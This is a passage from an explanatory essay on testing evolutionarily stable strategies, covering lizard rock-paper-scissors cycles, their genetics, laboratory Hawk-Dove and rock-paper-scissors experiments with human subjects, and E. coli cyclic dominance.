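This is one turn of a cycle, and it fits every version of rock–paper–scissors. The next turn would be smaller in the good version, the same size in the standard version, and larger in the bad version. A biologist would need at least two full turns to tell them apart, and probably many more. The study had between 62 and 127 males a year, and in a population of 62, chance alone would typically move a share of one third by about six percentage points in a generation. Genome Biology's *Rock, paper, scissors, lizard* (2000) reports a follow-up by Zamudio and Sinervo, which found that the three types can coexist stably. This does not identify the version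 either, since the types can coexist at a fixed mixture or in an endless cycle.

Another approach is to try to calculate the answer from the payoffs. Sinervo and Lively estimated a male's fitness by counting the females whose home ranges overlapped only with his, and adding his share of the females whose ranges overlapped with those of several males. They then measured how this estimate changed with each neighbour of another colour.

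| Male | Neighbour | Year | Change in females per neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Orange | 1992 | 0.11 fewer to himself |
| Orange | Blue | 1993 | 1.10 more to himself |
| Yellow | Orange | 1992 | 0.23 more to himself and 0.54 more shared |
| Orange | Yellow | 1995 | 0.55 fewer shared |

The gains and losses have the signs of a rock–paper–scissors game, which is good evidence of which type of male beats which. But whether the equilibrium is an ESS depends on their relative sizes, and that can't be determined from these estimates, which come from different years and mix two kinds of access to females. The number of females on a male's home range is also an imperfect measure of his offspring, particularly when his rivals specialise in sneaking.

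The original model also assumed that males inherit their colour through three genetic variants. Sinervo and Lively had estimated the heritability of throat colour at 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. But Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants, in a region that regulates a single gene. One is associated with orange throats and the other with blue, and yellow males appear to have the same genetic background as blue ones. According to The New York Times (2026), a male needs two copies of the orange variant to become orange. Corl suspects that the other males turn blue only if they win some territory. The researchers could not check this by breeding lizards, because males don't develop their colours in captivity.

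If this is right, the lizards inherit two strategies instead of three: "be orange" and "be blue or yellow, depending on circumstances". Tests should then compare these two strategies. The equilibrium may not need to be stable against a mutant that is always yellow, because such a mutant may not exist. The cycle also becomes harder to explain, because under the replicator dynamic a population with two inherited strategies has only one independent share, which can only move towards a resting point. Something else must keep the lizards cycling, such as overshooting from one annual generation to the next, or a change in how many of the flexible males turn yellow. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, rock–paper–scissors dynamics preserved the three colours better under the two-variant system than under the three-variant one.

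### Hawk–Dove with known payoffs

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs themselves. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, paid students to play the Hawk-Dove game.

| Payoff to the row player | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

The symmetric equilibrium strategy is to play Hawk with probability two thirds. If a share p of a single population plays Hawk, this strategy earns 9(⅔ − p)² more than the population average, so it passes all four tests.

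Seven of the eight sessions had twelve subjects, and one had ten. Subjects played twenty two-minute periods and could switch between Hawk and Dove, which had neutral labels, at any time. For ten periods, each subject played against everyone else in the session. For the other ten, the software divided the subjects into two groups, and each subject played only against members of the other group. The experimenters never told subjects which arrangement they were playing under.

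The software gave each subject a random strategy at the start of every period, so the Hawk share began near one half. In the single population, the share rose to about two thirds within a few seconds and stayed there on average. An ESS should show this kind of return, and the starting points were far enough from the equilibrium to give some support to the global tests. They did not cover the whole range, because with twelve subjects a random start puts ten or more on the same strategy only about 4 per cent of the time.

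With two groups, the mixture is no longer stable. If one group plays Hawk slightly more often, Dove becomes the better reply for the other group, which makes Hawk more attractive to the first. The two groups did move apart, and by the end of a period their Hawk shares differed by about 60 percentage points. When the same two sets of people played as one population, their shares differed by 23 points, and chance alone would produce about 21.

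The movement took time, so a short experiment could make an unstable mixture look stable. Oprea and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Friedman, with only 10 to 16 rounds of each game, in which two-group play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent of cases.

Earlier periods also affected the outcome. Sometimes the random start put one group above two thirds Hawk and the other below. The groups kept to that split about 90 per cent of the time if it matched the previous period's result, but only about half the time if it reversed it. The replicator dynamic misses this effect because it depends only on the current shares, while people remember who gave way last time.

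### The same equilibrium, stable and unstable

Rock–paper–scissors allows a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can change the equilibrium's stability without moving the equilibrium. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015) gave players nothing for a loss and 1 point for a draw. A win earned 1.1 points in the bad version of the game, 2 in the standard version and 4 in the good version. The equal mixture is the equilibrium strategy in all three.

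The researchers recruited 360 students for 30 sessions, ten at each of three payoffs. In each session, twelve people played 100 rounds, facing all eleven others in every round. The researchers measured distance from equilibrium as the number of players who would have to switch moves for each move to have four players. If everyone chose at random with equal probabilities, a session's average distance would be about 1.9 players, and 95 per cent of sessions would fall between 1.70 and 2.11.

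| Points for a win | Tests passed by the equal mixture | Sessions above the chance range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | none | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | NSS, GNSS | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | all four | 0 of 10 |

Groups with the unstable game reached the equilibrium and then left it, so slow settling alone does not explain the difference. The difference remained when Hoffman and colleagues counted only the rounds after a group had first played exactly four of each move.

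The experiment therefore separates strategies that pass the weak tests from those that fail them, but it can't separate the weak tests from the strict ones, since groups playing for 2 points looked the same as groups playing for 4. The researchers point out that some learning rules, such as a best response with random errors, also make the equilibrium stable in the 2-point game.

The money at stake may be another reason. Suppose that six players choose Rock and three choose each of the other moves, with 4 points for a win. By the formula given earlier, the equal mixture earns only about half a point more per round than the group average, which is half a cent, since 100 points were worth a dollar. A Paper player earns 7.5 points more. Players therefore have a much stronger incentive to switch to the current best reply than to return to equal shares, but the strict tests depend on the smaller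 difference.

Another problem with equal thirds is that people who ignored the payoffs and guessed would produce them too. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) avoided this problem by using games whose equilibrium is a quarter Rock, a quarter Paper and half Scissors.

| Payoff to the row player | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
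|---|---|---|---|
| Stable game: Rock | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| Stable game: Paper | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| Stable game: Scissors | 24 | 96 | 36 |
| Unstable game: Rock | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| Unstable game: Paper | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| Unstable game: Scissors | 0 | 72 | 60 |

Let u and v be the amounts by which the shares of Rock and Paper exceed a quarter. The equilibrium strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff is 18u² + 24uv + 54v² in the stable game and −(54u² + 24uv + 18v²) in the unstable one. The first expression is positive and the second negative at every state except the equilibrium, so the same strategy passes all four tests in the stable game and none in the unstable one.

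Each of the eleven sessions had eight subjects. A coloured map on the screen showed what every possible mixture would currently earn. In some periods subjects could adjust their choice at any time, either instantly or gradually, and in others they chose in nine-second rounds. The table gives the average squared distance between the group's mixture and the equilibrium.

| How subjects chose | Stable game | Unstable game |
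|---|---|---|
| Continuously, with gradual change | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Continuously, with instant change | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| In rounds, mixtures allowed | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| In rounds, pure strategies only | 0.093 | 0.129 |

Groups stayed closer to equilibrium in the stable game under all four conditions. The last row should be corrected for chance, because eight people who each picked a pure strategy at random with the equilibrium probabilities would still be 0.078 from equilibrium on average. Most of the distance in the stable game may therefore be due to chance.

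### Cycles that do not die out

The stable game's equilibrium is a GESS, so every population should converge to it under the best response dynamic. But when subjects adjusted continuously, the group kept circling it at a distance of about 0.1. The cycles usually shrank over the five periods of a block but did not disappear. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps that were too large. This fits their data, in which the distances were smallest when the software forced subjects to move gradually.

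*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* reports no clear cycles in the stable game when subjects chose in rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this. It reports two mathematical mistakes in the original paper's method of counting cycles and, after correcting them, significant cycles in every condition with rounds.

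A larger experiment supports the critics. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, divided 360 students into 60 groups of six, who played 300 rounds in random pairs. A draw earned 1 point and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. At all five payoffs, the groups cycled from Rock towards Paper and then Scissors, completing a cycle every 32 to 56 rounds on average. The rate did not depend significantly on the payoff for winning, and the cycles were no slower in the second half of the rounds.

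The equal mixture is a GESS when a win earns 4 points or more, so inferring neutral stability from an unending cycle would have been wrong for most of these groups.

Wang and colleagues trace the cycles to how players reacted to their last result. Winners tended to repeat their move. Losers tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's, except in the 1.1-point game. A model with only these measured reactions reproduced the cycling rates well. A rule that depends on the previous round is not one of the three pure strategies or a mixture of them. Players in a group of six that meets for 300 rounds are in a repeated game, which has many more strategies, so the tests had compared the equal mixture with the wrong set of mutants.

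### Learning, breeding and the direction of change

People in these experiments could adopt a strategy that nobody around them was using, so the results are more relevant to learning rules, such as the best response dynamic, than to inheritance.

Bacteria come closer to the biological model because they breed quickly and inherit their strategies. In a well-known system, one strain of *Escherichia coli* makes a toxin, a second resists it and a third is sensitive to it, and each outcompetes one of the others. Kuhn, Junier and colleagues grew the three together in small 3D-printed vessels for *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023). The strains met the requirements for a cycle of dominance, but the researchers saw neither clear cycles nor long-term coexistence. As with the lizards, knowing which type beats which was not enough to predict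 the outcome.

Defenders of the ESS can reply that it is meant to predict the direction in which behaviour changes, and that it does this well. Adding weight to a spider makes its opponent more likely to retreat. Splitting one population into two breaks up the Hawk–Dove mixture. When Cason and colleagues changed the payoffs of their unstable game so that the predicted cycle ran in the opposite direction, the observed cycle reversed too. Riechert and Hammerstein add that the theory is intended for cases in which the genetics are unknown, and that it requires only enough inherited variation for selection to act on. They concede that when a population contains more than two types, the ESS test can miss some stable genetic mixtures.

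This is a fair defence of using payoffs to explain behaviour, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the four tests. In both the standard and good versions of rock–paper–scissors, players have the same reason to switch from Rock to Paper when Rock is common. The versions differ in whether the cycle shrinks, which is hard to see in small groups. If players in Hoffman and colleagues' groups of twelve chose at random, about 16 per cent of them would have to switch to make the three moves equally common. With 1,200 players, only about 1.6 per cent would, so an experimenter would have a much better chance of seeing a weak pull towards equilibrium.
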